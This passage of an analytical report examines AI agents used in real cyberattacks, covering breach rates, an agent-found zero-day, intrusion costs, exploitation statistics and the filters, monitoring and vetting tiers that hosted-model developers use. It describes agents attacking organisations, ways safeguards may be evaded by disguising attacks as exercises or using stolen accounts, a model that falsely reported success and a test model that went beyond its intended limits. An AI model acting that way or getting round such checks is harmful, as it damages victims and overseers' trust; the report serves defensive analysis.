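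The gap between NorForge's rate and Unit 42's is too wide to be due to luck. If each of 19 organisations had a 10% chance of being breached, the attackers would breach 10 or more only about four times in a million.

Part of the gap comes from the size of the target. NorForge counted attacks mostly aimed at individual websites, whereas Unit 42 counted organisations, which may have dozens of systems exposed to the internet. An agent that fails on nine of an organisation's systems and gets into the tenth has breached the organisation, but its success rate per system is 10%.

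The results also depend on the definition of success. Unit 42 counted any unauthorised access or data theft as a success, including a case where the agent collected about 500 user records through a registration service open to anyone. An operator who wanted control of a server would count that case as a failure.

The spies also knew more about some targets and tried harder. The shared passwords for the semiconductor supplier gave the agent an advantage it could not have had at a shop picked from a list, and second attempts with a stronger model would have added successes. But Help Net Security describes such preparation for only one target, so it may explain less of the gap than the broader counting method does.

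CrowdStrike's nine confirmed cases come to less than 5% of the organisations attacked. Nine is a minimum, because CrowdStrike can only confirm a break-in where it has evidence from the victim's network or the attacker's records. The campaign had also run for only 11 days when CrowdStrike counted. Some attacks may have been unfinished, since successful attacks in the NorForge case took almost a day each and some tasks took five days.

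### Failures and a new flaw

On 10 September, Amazon's analysts found a Cairn server that anyone could open without a password. It held an operator's instructions and two days of work by AI agents attacking East Asian universities. The operator had given the agents a list of addresses and asked for "shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a machine. Amazon has moderate confidence that China-linked hackers were behind the attacks.

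Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026) describes an operation at one university in which agents spent about 16 hours and 148 actions on a database that had no password. They also tried Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in 2021, on another service. Neither approach got them in. In another operation, the agents collected about 80 real usernames from staff lists, laboratory websites and research papers. They tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords over six hours, but none worked.

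The agents did succeed against a server running an application that uses AI to help label medical images. They found that the application failed to check the names of uploaded files properly, which let them write files anywhere on the server. This took about 11 minutes from when they started mapping the application's functions. In a later session, they used the flaw to gain full control of the server.

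Amazon found no fix, advisory or earlier mention of the flaw in the application MONAI Label, and concluded with high confidence that it was a zero-day. *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has since added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that federal agencies must patch. The maintainers have released a fix.

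Help Net Security presents the case as nearly a day of failures followed by a success. Bot Mutiny's account describes separate operations against different targets, which makes it less clear that the agents learned from the failures. Either way, the 11 minutes cover only the time on a vulnerable application, not the hours the agents spent on other systems, so they are a poor guide to how long a university can expect to resist an attack.

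The case shows that an agent can find a new flaw during an attack without anyone telling it to look for one. The flaw in MONAI Label came from an old and well-understood kind of mistake, so the case doesn't show that agents in the field can break hardened software such as a browser. A person later gave the agents a connection into a second university's network, which ran the same application. Amazon infers that the operator had used the same flaw to create that connection, but did not observe this.

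### From a published fix to an attack

The clearest case of attackers using language models to exploit known vulnerabilities on a mass scale is the August 2026 campaign against hundreds of organisations through two flaws in PaperCut. Mynavi News identifies the flaws as CVE-2026-81578, which let attackers skip the login, and CVE-2026-82078, which involved how the program loads code. Together, they could let an outsider run commands without a password.

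According to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, the attacker used language models to test the flaws, draw up lists of targets and carry out the attacks. The organisations attacked were not necessarily all breached. The evidence also does not show how much the attacker did personally, because observers inferred part of the models' role from the attacker's behaviour.

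On 16 November, Google's threat analysts described exploit_agent, a framework that appears to go from a security fix to an attack without human involvement. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a fix, looks for the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it. Google found the framework on a server that its operator had left open. Comments in the files were in Russian, and records of victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

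Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, described attackers moving from early experiments with AI towards large-scale use. By then, Google had seen an attacker use AI to help find a flaw and write an exploit. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, said that exploit_agent was the first example her team had identified of an attacker automating the whole sequence, including the break-in.

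It is harder to tell how well exploit_agent works. The server held data stolen from victims, but it also held ordinary tools for guessing passwords and controlling hacked websites, so the data may have come from attacks that did not involve the agent. The framework was described as a "pilot" in a note in the configuration file. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, cautiously described it as a system set up to go from a software fix to an "attempted break-in". Without a published count of its successes and failures, exploit_agent is better evidence of what attackers are trying to automate than of what they have achieved.

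### How the attackers got in

Known vulnerabilities account for only part of these intrusions. The table sorts the cases in which an account describes how the attackers got in.

| Way in | Cases |
|---|---|
| Known vulnerability with a CVE number | 3 NetScaler systems and 11 Marimo servers in July; an unknown number of PaperCut servers |
| Weak passwords or stolen keys | An industry standards body and a semiconductor company (Unit 42); a Greek government body (CrowdStrike) |
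| Misconfiguration or a fault in an organisation's own system | A US teachers' union and a defence-policy programme (Unit 42); a pharmaceutical company (CrowdStrike) |
| New flaw in published software | One university server, and probably a second (Amazon) |

The first row counts machines, while the others count mostly organisations. Some cases fit more than one row. At the standards body, for instance, the agents guessed dozens of passwords and also overwrote a live ballot document in cloud storage that anyone could write to.

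Gambit, NorForge, Unit 42 and CrowdStrike together count roughly 150 breached organisations, and the table explains only six of those breaches. In its account of the Unit 42 campaign, Help Net Security lists old CVEs, weak passwords and faulty login systems among the ways in, but does not say how often each one worked. A firm percentage for the share of breaches that used known vulnerabilities would therefore be misleading.

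Faults in organisations' own systems don't fit neatly into the usual categories. At the teachers' union, a fault in the way the site created accounts let the agents obtain valid logins, and Cairn's records show access to more than a million members' details. Such a fault may exist on only one website, in which case it would have no CVE entry and no software maker would publish a fix. The agent has to find the fault itself, as it would a zero-day, though the fault may be much simpler than one in widely used software.

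ITPro reports a case from Google in which an attacker used an AI coding agent to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours.

Unit 42 concludes that AI increased the number of attacks and the range of systems targeted, but did not make the attacks more complex. The Amazon case is an exception, though the flaw was simple. In the other cases, patching promptly would have stopped only some of the attacks, and better control of passwords and keys would have stopped several more.

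There is less direct evidence that agents exploit known vulnerabilities unaided than the benchmark results might suggest. The agent in the July campaign failed and a person succeeded, and the agents at the university failed to exploit Log4Shell. These are only two cases, and the targets may not have been vulnerable, whereas researchers make sure that the flaw is present in a benchmark.

### Which attacks come to light

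Investigators saw most of these campaigns because attackers or their agents carelessly exposed servers or files. NorForge and Amazon found open control panels, Google found an open server, and in Unit 42's July case an agent published its operator's files. Bot Mutiny also cites a case in which researchers found an attacker's ARTEX and Claude records in open folders after attacks on South Korean banks. Attackers who protect their servers are much less likely to appear in this evidence.

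This bias probably hides the most skilled attackers, who may use agents more effectively. It also exaggerates the importance of Cairn, because a researcher who searches for open Cairn panels will find attackers who use Cairn. Help Net Security counts four security companies that documented real attacks using Cairn within about two months, but that number could reflect how easy Cairn's panels are to find as well as how popular it is.

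Agents are also currently fairly easy to notice. Google's analysts say that the frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed and leave distinctive traffic and code. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) likewise describes attackers whose agents used standard tools but left recognisable traces. Investigators may therefore identify a larger share of agent attacks than of human attacks, while still missing the quieter agent attacks.

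An open control panel records failed attacks as well as successful ones, which is why NorForge could report that about nine in ten tasks did not reach their goal. In an ordinary investigation, someone called in after a break-in sees the attack that succeeded and may never learn how many attacks on other targets failed.

The successes shown on a panel need more checking. Cairn stops when the model determines that it has met the goal, and models sometimes wrongly report success, as Claude did in the GTG-1002 campaign and several frameworks did in Peng and colleagues' tests. Even for the attack that most impressed Fagerland, the evidence comes partly from the agents' own reports. Confirmation from victims is stronger evidence, but Reuters obtained it from only a handful of the companies it identified. CrowdStrike's nine cases are better supported because the attackers installed a backdoor at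 those organisations. The companies that investigate these attacks also sell protection against them, which gives them a reason to emphasise the attackers' successes.

Settling Rudis's objection that AI mainly makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper would require a comparison with human attackers working on similar targets for a similar length of time, which an open panel can't provide.

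## From attempts to intrusions: cost, volume and exploitation statistics

An attacker whose agents fail nine times in ten can still break into many organisations if each attempt is cheap. The expected number of intrusions is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, so ten times as many attempts make up for a success rate ten times lower.

If attackers were already using AI agents to exploit known flaws on a large scale, statistics on exploited vulnerabilities might show it. The number of published flaws rose steeply in 2026, and the number that attackers exploit rose less. But the statistics count flaws rather than break-ins, and they end before most of the autumn's campaigns.

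### The price of an intrusion

The best cost figures come from NorForge's study of the attacks on online shops. Reuters reports that Snorre Fagerland of NorForge put the attacker's spending on tokens at roughly $5,000. That comes to about $4 per attempt over some 1,200 sites, and about $50 per intrusion for about 100 break-ins.

The cost per intrusion is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. The table shows what the same $5,000 would have bought at lower success rates.

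| Success rate | Expected intrusions from 1,200 attempts | Token cost per intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% (NorForge's estimate) | 100 | $50 |
| 5% | 60 | $83 |
| 1% | 12 | $417 |
| 0.1% | 1.2 | $4,167 |

An agent that succeeds in 1% of attempts would look nearly useless on a benchmark, but an attacker might still pay $417 for access to a shop's payment system. At a 0.1% success rate, the attack would make sense only against much more valuable targets.

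TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* describes the $50 as an estimate, not a confirmed bill. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that NorForge put the average cost of a task at about $5, including failed and abandoned ones. It adds that Fagerland inferred the model, DeepSeek's inexpensive V4.1 Flash, from the name of a software component. Nobody has confirmed all of the break-ins. If only half of them were real, the cost per intrusion would be $100, which is still very low.

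GPT-5.5 cost about $260 per success on ExploitGym, where the targets were much harder to attack than an ordinary online shop. The NorForge figure therefore shows how cheaply agents can attack weakly protected websites, but it would be a poor guide to the cost of attacking a browser or a well-run bank.

### What the token cost leaves out

The $5,000 doesn't include servers or the operator's time. The attacker had to choose a type of target, write the instructions and set up 14 control panels. This expense and work are mostly fixed, so they matter less as the number of attempts grows.

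The $50 figure also leaves out everything that happens after the break-in. The agents were trying to install software that would let the attacker return, and Fagerland thinks the aim was to use the shops' payment systems later. Making money from that access would take more work and increase the risk of arrest. The figure therefore doesn't measure the attacker's profit or the victim's loss.

The token cost may overstate what some attackers pay, because they use other people's accounts. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, handled several cases in 2026 in which intruders ran up AI charges at a victim's expense. Some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day, and the worst cases reached $1 million. Underground shops resell such access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens.

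### Trying again and trying elsewhere

An attacker can use cheap attempts in two ways, by trying the same target again or by moving on to new ones.

If an attacker tries one target *k* times and each try independently has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 5% chance per try, ten tries give about 40%. The real figure is usually lower, because an agent that fails once often fails again for the same reason.

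Suppose an agent always breaks into 5% of targets and never into the other 95%. Its success rate is 5% after one try and still 5% after ten. Now suppose that 10% of targets are breakable and that each try on those works half the time. The success rate is again 5% after one try, but almost 10% after ten. A researcher who allows only one try can't tell these cases apart. In tests of Kimi-K2.5 on web flaws, 16 tries barely improved on one, which resembles the case where the agent either always or never breaks into a given target.

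An attacker who moves on to new targets avoids this problem. Even if failures share a cause, the expected number of intrusions equals the number of attempts times the average success rate, as long as that rate stays the same. It may fall, because an attacker who starts with the weakest sites will find the rest harder, and because owners keep fixing flaws.

The success rate can also be tiny if every scan or action counts as an attempt. Outpost24's *Agentic AI Security Risks* describes an Anthropic test that went beyond its intended limits, in which a model scanned about 9,000 targets before it found one it could break into. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. A scan or a single action costs far less than the $4 that NorForge's attacker spent per site, so these success rates can be used in the same formula only with the cost per scan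 or action.

### VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. This was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of new CVE entries grew by 45%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities and exploits.

Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in 2025 (194) and 2024 (196), apparently over periods of the same length. However, the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days.

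These two findings are compatible. The table shows how long after publication the first evidence of exploitation appeared, using counts from VulnCheck's full report, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

| Time after publication | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1–31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32–365 days | 26% | 32% |
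| 1–2 years | 10% | 11% |
| More than 2 years | 26% | 19% |

The median fell from 120 to 80 days, mainly because flaws more than two years old made up a smaller part of the list. The share exploited within 31 days hardly changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The drop in the median is therefore weak evidence that attackers are exploiting new flaws sooner.

The second row is more suggestive, because an agent that builds exploits from published fixes would help attackers most in the first month after publication. VulnCheck counted 80 flaws first exploited between 1 and 31 days after publication in all of 2025, and 75 in only six months of 2026. But exploitation on or before publication became less common, so part of the increase may reflect CVE entries coming out sooner, which would move the same attack from the first row to the second.

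### Flaws that AI helped to find

Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI, combining his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers had exploited 14 of these flaws, or 1.3%. This figure measures how often attackers exploit flaws that AI helped to find, not how often they use AI themselves.

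Garrity compares the 1.3% with a general exploitation rate of 1.4% and concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely than others to attract attackers. The comparison is loose because he calculates the 1.4% by dividing all newly exploited flaws, including those published years ago, by the CVE entries published in the same six months. That implies about 35,000 new entries, and the 200 or so flaws exploited within a month are only about 0.6% of them.

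By that standard, attackers may have exploited AI-found flaws more often than most other flaws, though some of the AI-found ones had probably been public for longer than a month. With only 14 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, which is too wide a range to settle the question.

*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that half of the flaws Google considers likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this largely reflects which software researchers choose to examine with their agents. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups followed within seven days. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*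 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Google treats such cases as an early indicator and not yet a trend.

The largest source of AI-discovered vulnerabilities has produced few published CVE entries. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. Garrity could trace only 126 of them, about one in 180, to published CVE entries, and attackers had exploited one of those 126. He also found that Anthropic's public ledger of findings had not grown since its launch in May, when it held 1,611 entries, although more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadline.

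Garrity concludes that AI-assisted discovery has been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". The Glasswing figures cast doubt on how useful the 23,019 findings have been so far. They are weaker evidence that the findings are harmless, because an outsider can't exploit an unpublished flaw without finding it independently. Some findings may also have led to fixes without a CVE entry. Google notes that cloud providers often fix AI-found flaws in their own systems without requesting a CVE entry.

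### Google's count

Google's analysts found faster growth, with new CVE entries rising from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Help Net Security's November article reported that disclosures and exploits both nearly doubled from January to August. The average number of flaws exploited per month rose less, from 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in 2026, or about 70%.

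If the totals include zero-days, known vulnerabilities account for roughly 60% of that increase. On that assumption, they rose from about 2.5 a month to seven, while zero-days rose from an average of eight a month to 11.

Google suggests that AI may be part of the reason. TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) quotes the company's tentative explanation that attackers may find it easier to have language models analyse fixes and published exploits than to look for new flaws. The counts are consistent with this, but they don't record which tools the attackers used.

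Google counted 22 zero-days in August 2026. Without that month, the 2026 average falls to about nine a month, hardly more than in 2025. If zero-days occurred independently, an average of nine would almost never produce a month with 22, but exploited flaws tend to come in clusters. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports Google's warning that a single campaign, or several software makers publishing at once, can shift monthly numbers this small.

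Later counts are needed to tell whether August was exceptional, but Google's report of 16 November repeated the August figure without giving a newer one, and VulnCheck's data end in June. Citrix fixed two NetScaler zero-days in September that attackers were already using, but individual cases can't show whether the August rate continued. Neither count covers the attacks on online shops, which began on 25 September, or Vapor Panda's attacks, which began on 17 October.

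### Do the counts conflict?

VulnCheck's monthly figure is more than four times Google's, and the two companies report very different growth. The table shows how the counts differ.

| | VulnCheck | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | January–June | January–August |
| Exploited flaws | 495 (about 83 a month) | 141 (about 18 a month) |
| Year of publication | Any | Apparently 2026 only |
| Early exploitation | On or before the day the CVE entry appears | Before a fix is public |
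| Exploited flaws as a share of new entries | 1.4% | 0.23% |
| Growth in exploitation | 10% over the previous six months | About 70% over the 2025 monthly average |

The entry "apparently 2026 only" is an inference. Google says attackers exploited 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. If that 0.23% is the 141 flaws, about 61,000 were disclosed, which fits the monthly disclosure figures.

The two companies also track different software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that 163 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws were in content management systems, which people use to run websites, and many of these were in WordPress plug-ins. A company that tracks every exploited plug-in will get a much higher total than one that concentrates on large intrusions.

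Sources also define early exploitation differently. Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers used before a fix was public. If attackers first exploit a flaw after a fix is public but before the flaw's CVE entry appears, VulnCheck counts it as exploited before publication, but Google does not count it as a zero-day.

The difference in growth is harder to explain. A different baseline doesn't account for it, because VulnCheck's 495 is only 12% above half of its 2025 total. Exploitation may have risen sharply in July and August, or it may have grown faster among the flaws that Google tracks. The published figures aren't enough to tell which. Both counts show that disclosures are growing fast and that attackers use only a small fraction of published flaws.

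### Why neither count isolates the effect of AI

Both counts record which flaws attackers used and when. Neither records whether an agent, a conventional program or a person carried out the attack.

Both lists also count each flaw once, however many organisations it lets attackers into. The PaperCut campaign targeted hundreds of organisations but would add only two flaws to either list. Attacks through a guessed password or a fault in one company's own website add none. An attacker could therefore make a hundred times as many attempts without changing either count, as long as the agents kept using the same flaws. This makes the steady figures from early 2026 weak evidence against the attempts-times-rate argument.

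Changes in reporting can also look like changes in attacks. Garrity links a jump in exploited flaws from 2024 onwards to security companies starting to register WordPress plug-in flaws in large numbers. Coverage is also uneven. VulnCheck runs vulnerable machines as decoys, and in the first half of 2026 attackers used 61 of the 495 flaws against them. Only 12 of those 61 were on the official list kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

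The number of published exploits would be a worse measure. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 CVE numbers and linked much of the growth to AI-written code, some of which didn't work. A rise in published exploits may therefore mean only that people are posting more code.

Defenders also affect these statistics when they use AI to find and publish more flaws. Exploitation could then rise even if no attacker used AI, because attackers would have more known vulnerabilities to exploit. To isolate the effect of attackers' use of AI, researchers would need to know how many organisations attackers entered through each flaw and what tools they used.

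### Easier ways in and operator hours

Sceptics argue that attackers have always had enough ways to break in. If they exploit only about one published flaw in 70 by VulnCheck's measure, or one in 431 by Google's, a better method of writing exploits may not remove the main obstacle. Many of the flaws they do use are easy to exploit. Rapid7, a security company, reports that 62% of the flaws exploited in the second quarter of 2026 required no action by a user, such as clicking a link, up from 53% a year earlier. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) concludes from VulnCheck's results that the threat level has not changed, while Garrity himself calls the impact "real but modest".

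Google's November findings support part of this view. Its analysts say that intrusions work as they did before, with attackers relying on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, but that their speed and scale have changed.

That change is the start of a reply to the sceptics, because an easy way in is useful only if someone has time to look for it. NorForge's roughly 100 successful attacks lasted almost 23 hours each, about 2,300 hours in total, which is more than a full-time employee works in a year. The attacker got through them in about three weeks, along with more than a thousand failures. These hours don't translate directly into saved labour, because a person might have given up on most of the sites much sooner. But much of an agent's advantage is that it can keep working on a target that isn't worth a person's time. Fagerland told Reuters he had expected such agents to need at least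 some supervision.

Conventional attack programs also save labour, by trying a known exploit on thousands of machines. They fail when a target differs from the one they were written for, whereas an agent can look for a related system or change its approach. Agents therefore probably make the most difference to organisations whose systems are too unusual for a fixed program but not valuable enough to attract a skilled attacker, which may include many small and medium-sized businesses.

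Removing the limit on operator hours may leave other limits in place. A criminal with access to 100 shops still has to steal something and turn it into money, and there is little evidence yet on how much of that work agents can do. Until they can do most of it, the number of break-ins could grow much faster than the damage.

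## Access controls on hosted models

Many of the strongest AI models are hosted, meaning they run on servers belonging to their developer or a cloud company, and users send them requests over the internet. The developer of a hosted model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It has no such control over a model that people download and run themselves.

In published tests on public models, access controls stopped every agent that openly tried to attack something. There is much less evidence on how they perform against people who hide what they are doing, and criminals also use stolen accounts. The controls block some legitimate security work too, so OpenAI and Anthropic relax them for people and organisations they have vetted.

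### Layers of control

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. These refusals can stop someone who plainly asks for an attack, but the model has only the text of the conversation and can't check whether the user owns the target. It may also mistake an attack for a legitimate exercise. In ExploitGym, for instance, GPT-5.4 refused only a small share of the tasks.

Filters, also called classifiers, are separate programs that scan requests and answers for signs of an attack. They can stop a request that the model would have accepted, and a developer can relax them for one customer without retraining the model. OpenAI says its filters may block a request, slow it down or send it to a different model.

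Identity checks tie an account to a real person or company. They discourage people who fear being caught and make it harder for banned users to return under another name, but they don't show what a user intends to do.

A developer that monitors accounts can spot an attack split into harmless-looking pieces by looking at many requests together. Monitoring requires keeping records of what customers do, which some companies don't want, and it may detect an attack too late to prevent the harm. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists prompts meant to bypass its safeguards better than its predecessor did, but that it is harder to monitor through its written reasoning under some adversarial conditions.

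Staged access means giving a new model to a small group first and to others later. It gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool, but it doesn't keep attackers from using the model once it is widely available.

Filters, monitoring and limits on new accounts depend on each other. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter misses 2% of disguised attacks and that tries are independent. An attacker who can try 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one attack through. If monitoring leads the developer to close the account after ten tries, the chance falls to about 18%, and the attacker needs another account to continue. A filter therefore needs monitoring as well, but monitoring achieves little if new accounts are easy to get.

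### What the filters stopped

ExploitGym provides the clearest independent test of filters. After the main runs, Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5. The filters blocked 88.2% of runs before the agent had used any tools. In the remaining runs, the agent averaged 4.4 valid model calls and never got past initial exploration. With the filters off, it had averaged 375 model calls per task.

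Wang and colleagues used their standard instructions in this test, which stated the objective openly, and did not try to evade the filters. The result shows that the filters recognise an undisguised attempt to write an exploit, which probably stops many careless or unskilled users. The test did not measure how often the filters would stop someone who rewords requests, divides the work among several accounts or lies about its purpose.

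Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a similar test that Anthropic ran on its own filters. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten simulated multi-stage attacks. The filters for ordinary users stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The filters for vetted defenders blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. The filters for professional attack testers blocked none, and the model succeeded 34 times.

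Those 34 successes are 68% of the attempts. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives almost the same rate, 67.6%, for the model with no safeguards. On this test, the filters for professional testers did not lower the success rate, so protection against misuse by those users rests on vetting and monitoring. Given the four successes at the defenders' level, someone who took over a defender's account could have completed about one attack in 12 without disguising anything. Anthropic says the results make it confident that it can share these skills safely with more defenders, but the published results do not include attempts to get round the filters.

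OpenAI's own figures help separate the effect of filters from that of trained refusals. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. Daybreak is OpenAI's suite of security products, and Blue and Red are two levels of vetted access.

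| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removes Sol's filters, but this hardly changed the result because the model itself still refused requests. OpenAI had to train a separate version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, that would complete most of them.

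Trained refusals are sometimes weaker than this. In the same announcement, OpenAI says Sol with Blue access did best on ExploitBench under the standard 300-turn limit, ahead of the specialised model. So Sol refused almost every request on one list but built browser exploits in another test. It probably treats a controlled exercise on a known flaw differently from a request for an attack tool with no such context. If so, the 2% figure may greatly understate how far an attacker could get by making real work look like an exercise.

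### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable and, with fewer safeguards, to vetted users as Claude Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its public models, including Fable 5.1, have conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work". These safeguards still allow people to review code, fix known problems and look for flaws in their own source code.

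This arrangement lets a developer sell its best model for ordinary work without giving everyone its hacking skills, but only the safeguards prevent public users from using those skills. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release Mythos Preview's capabilities to everyone. Such safeguards would have to be strong and precise. The public models' broad restrictions suggest that Anthropic has since made its safeguards stronger but less precise.

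OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. The public can use it with standard safeguards, while some vetted organisations get fewer refusals. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, as a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

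OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber at the highest risk level in its safety framework. It therefore added monitoring for cyber tasks, checks that the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, and limits on requests that could severely damage essential services. By default, requests from customers' own software must come from approved networks, which makes a stolen password hard to use from elsewhere.

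### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview. In June it expanded the project to about 200 organisations, provided they met its security criteria (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). The roughly 150 new organisations came from 15 countries (CyberScoop, *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*).

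Other security professionals could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which then had one level of access and relaxed the filters on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. According to an earlier Anthropic help page, *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, defenders could apply to do work with legitimate uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but the programme would never unlock certain other work.

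On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes into one programme with three tiers. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood in early December.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
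| Red Team | Authorised attack tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applying for Defense access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation provides its registration details. Both have to describe their security work.

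Red Team access requires proof of professional standing. A security firm can show, for example, that it has been credited in a recent CVE entry or holds a recognised testing accreditation. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a client reference or a redacted report. An in-house attack-testing team must show that its company has an established security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. All Red Team applicants must also run background checks and use devices that their organisation controls.

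Applicants for Specialized access must prove they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most operators to need only Defense access. Glasswing members moved into the Specialized tier without a new review for the models they already used.

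A later October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* promised a decision within seven business days and did not yet accept security products built on the models. By December, the target for Defense access was two days, and companies could apply to sell defensive products as long as customers could neither direct the model nor see its raw output. The programme had also added Mythos 5.2. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that vetted government security teams could use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's separate cloud for US government work.

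In eight months, Anthropic widened access to its strongest security models from about 50 hand-picked organisations to any individual with a paid account who passes the checks, although filters still block individuals from attack testing. Researchers who work alone may have lost some access, because only organisations can now join the tier that allows exploit writing.

Members of the programme must accept monitoring, so they normally have to let Anthropic keep their data. Bedrock, Amazon's service for using other companies' models, doesn't yet allow people to review automated warnings about misuse, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations it has already exempted from data retention. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

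### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. In August it reorganised access into Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for authorised attack testing and vulnerability research. By the end of November, OpenAI listed these levels of access:

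| Models | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
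| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue access but not for Red. Astra therefore gives extra help to an employee with Blue access whose company also has Red approval, but not to an independent researcher. In mid-November OpenAI said it was working to reduce Astra's refusals for all Blue users. Two weeks later it had done so only for those whose organisations had Red approval, and GPT-6.2 Astra was still limited to Red.

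Individual applicants for OpenAI's trusted cyber access must be at least 18, have a paid account and pass an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the check includes a government ID. Applicants also need a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September for the key requirement, but later gave existing users until 1 October, according to its help page. Organisations describe their security skills and the defensive work they plan to do. OpenAI publishes less detail than Anthropic about the proof organisations need.

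The checks can go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification of individual Blue users, withdrew access from the affected accounts, apologised and asked the users to apply again. It has not said how many people this affected or whether the fault had let in unsuitable applicants.

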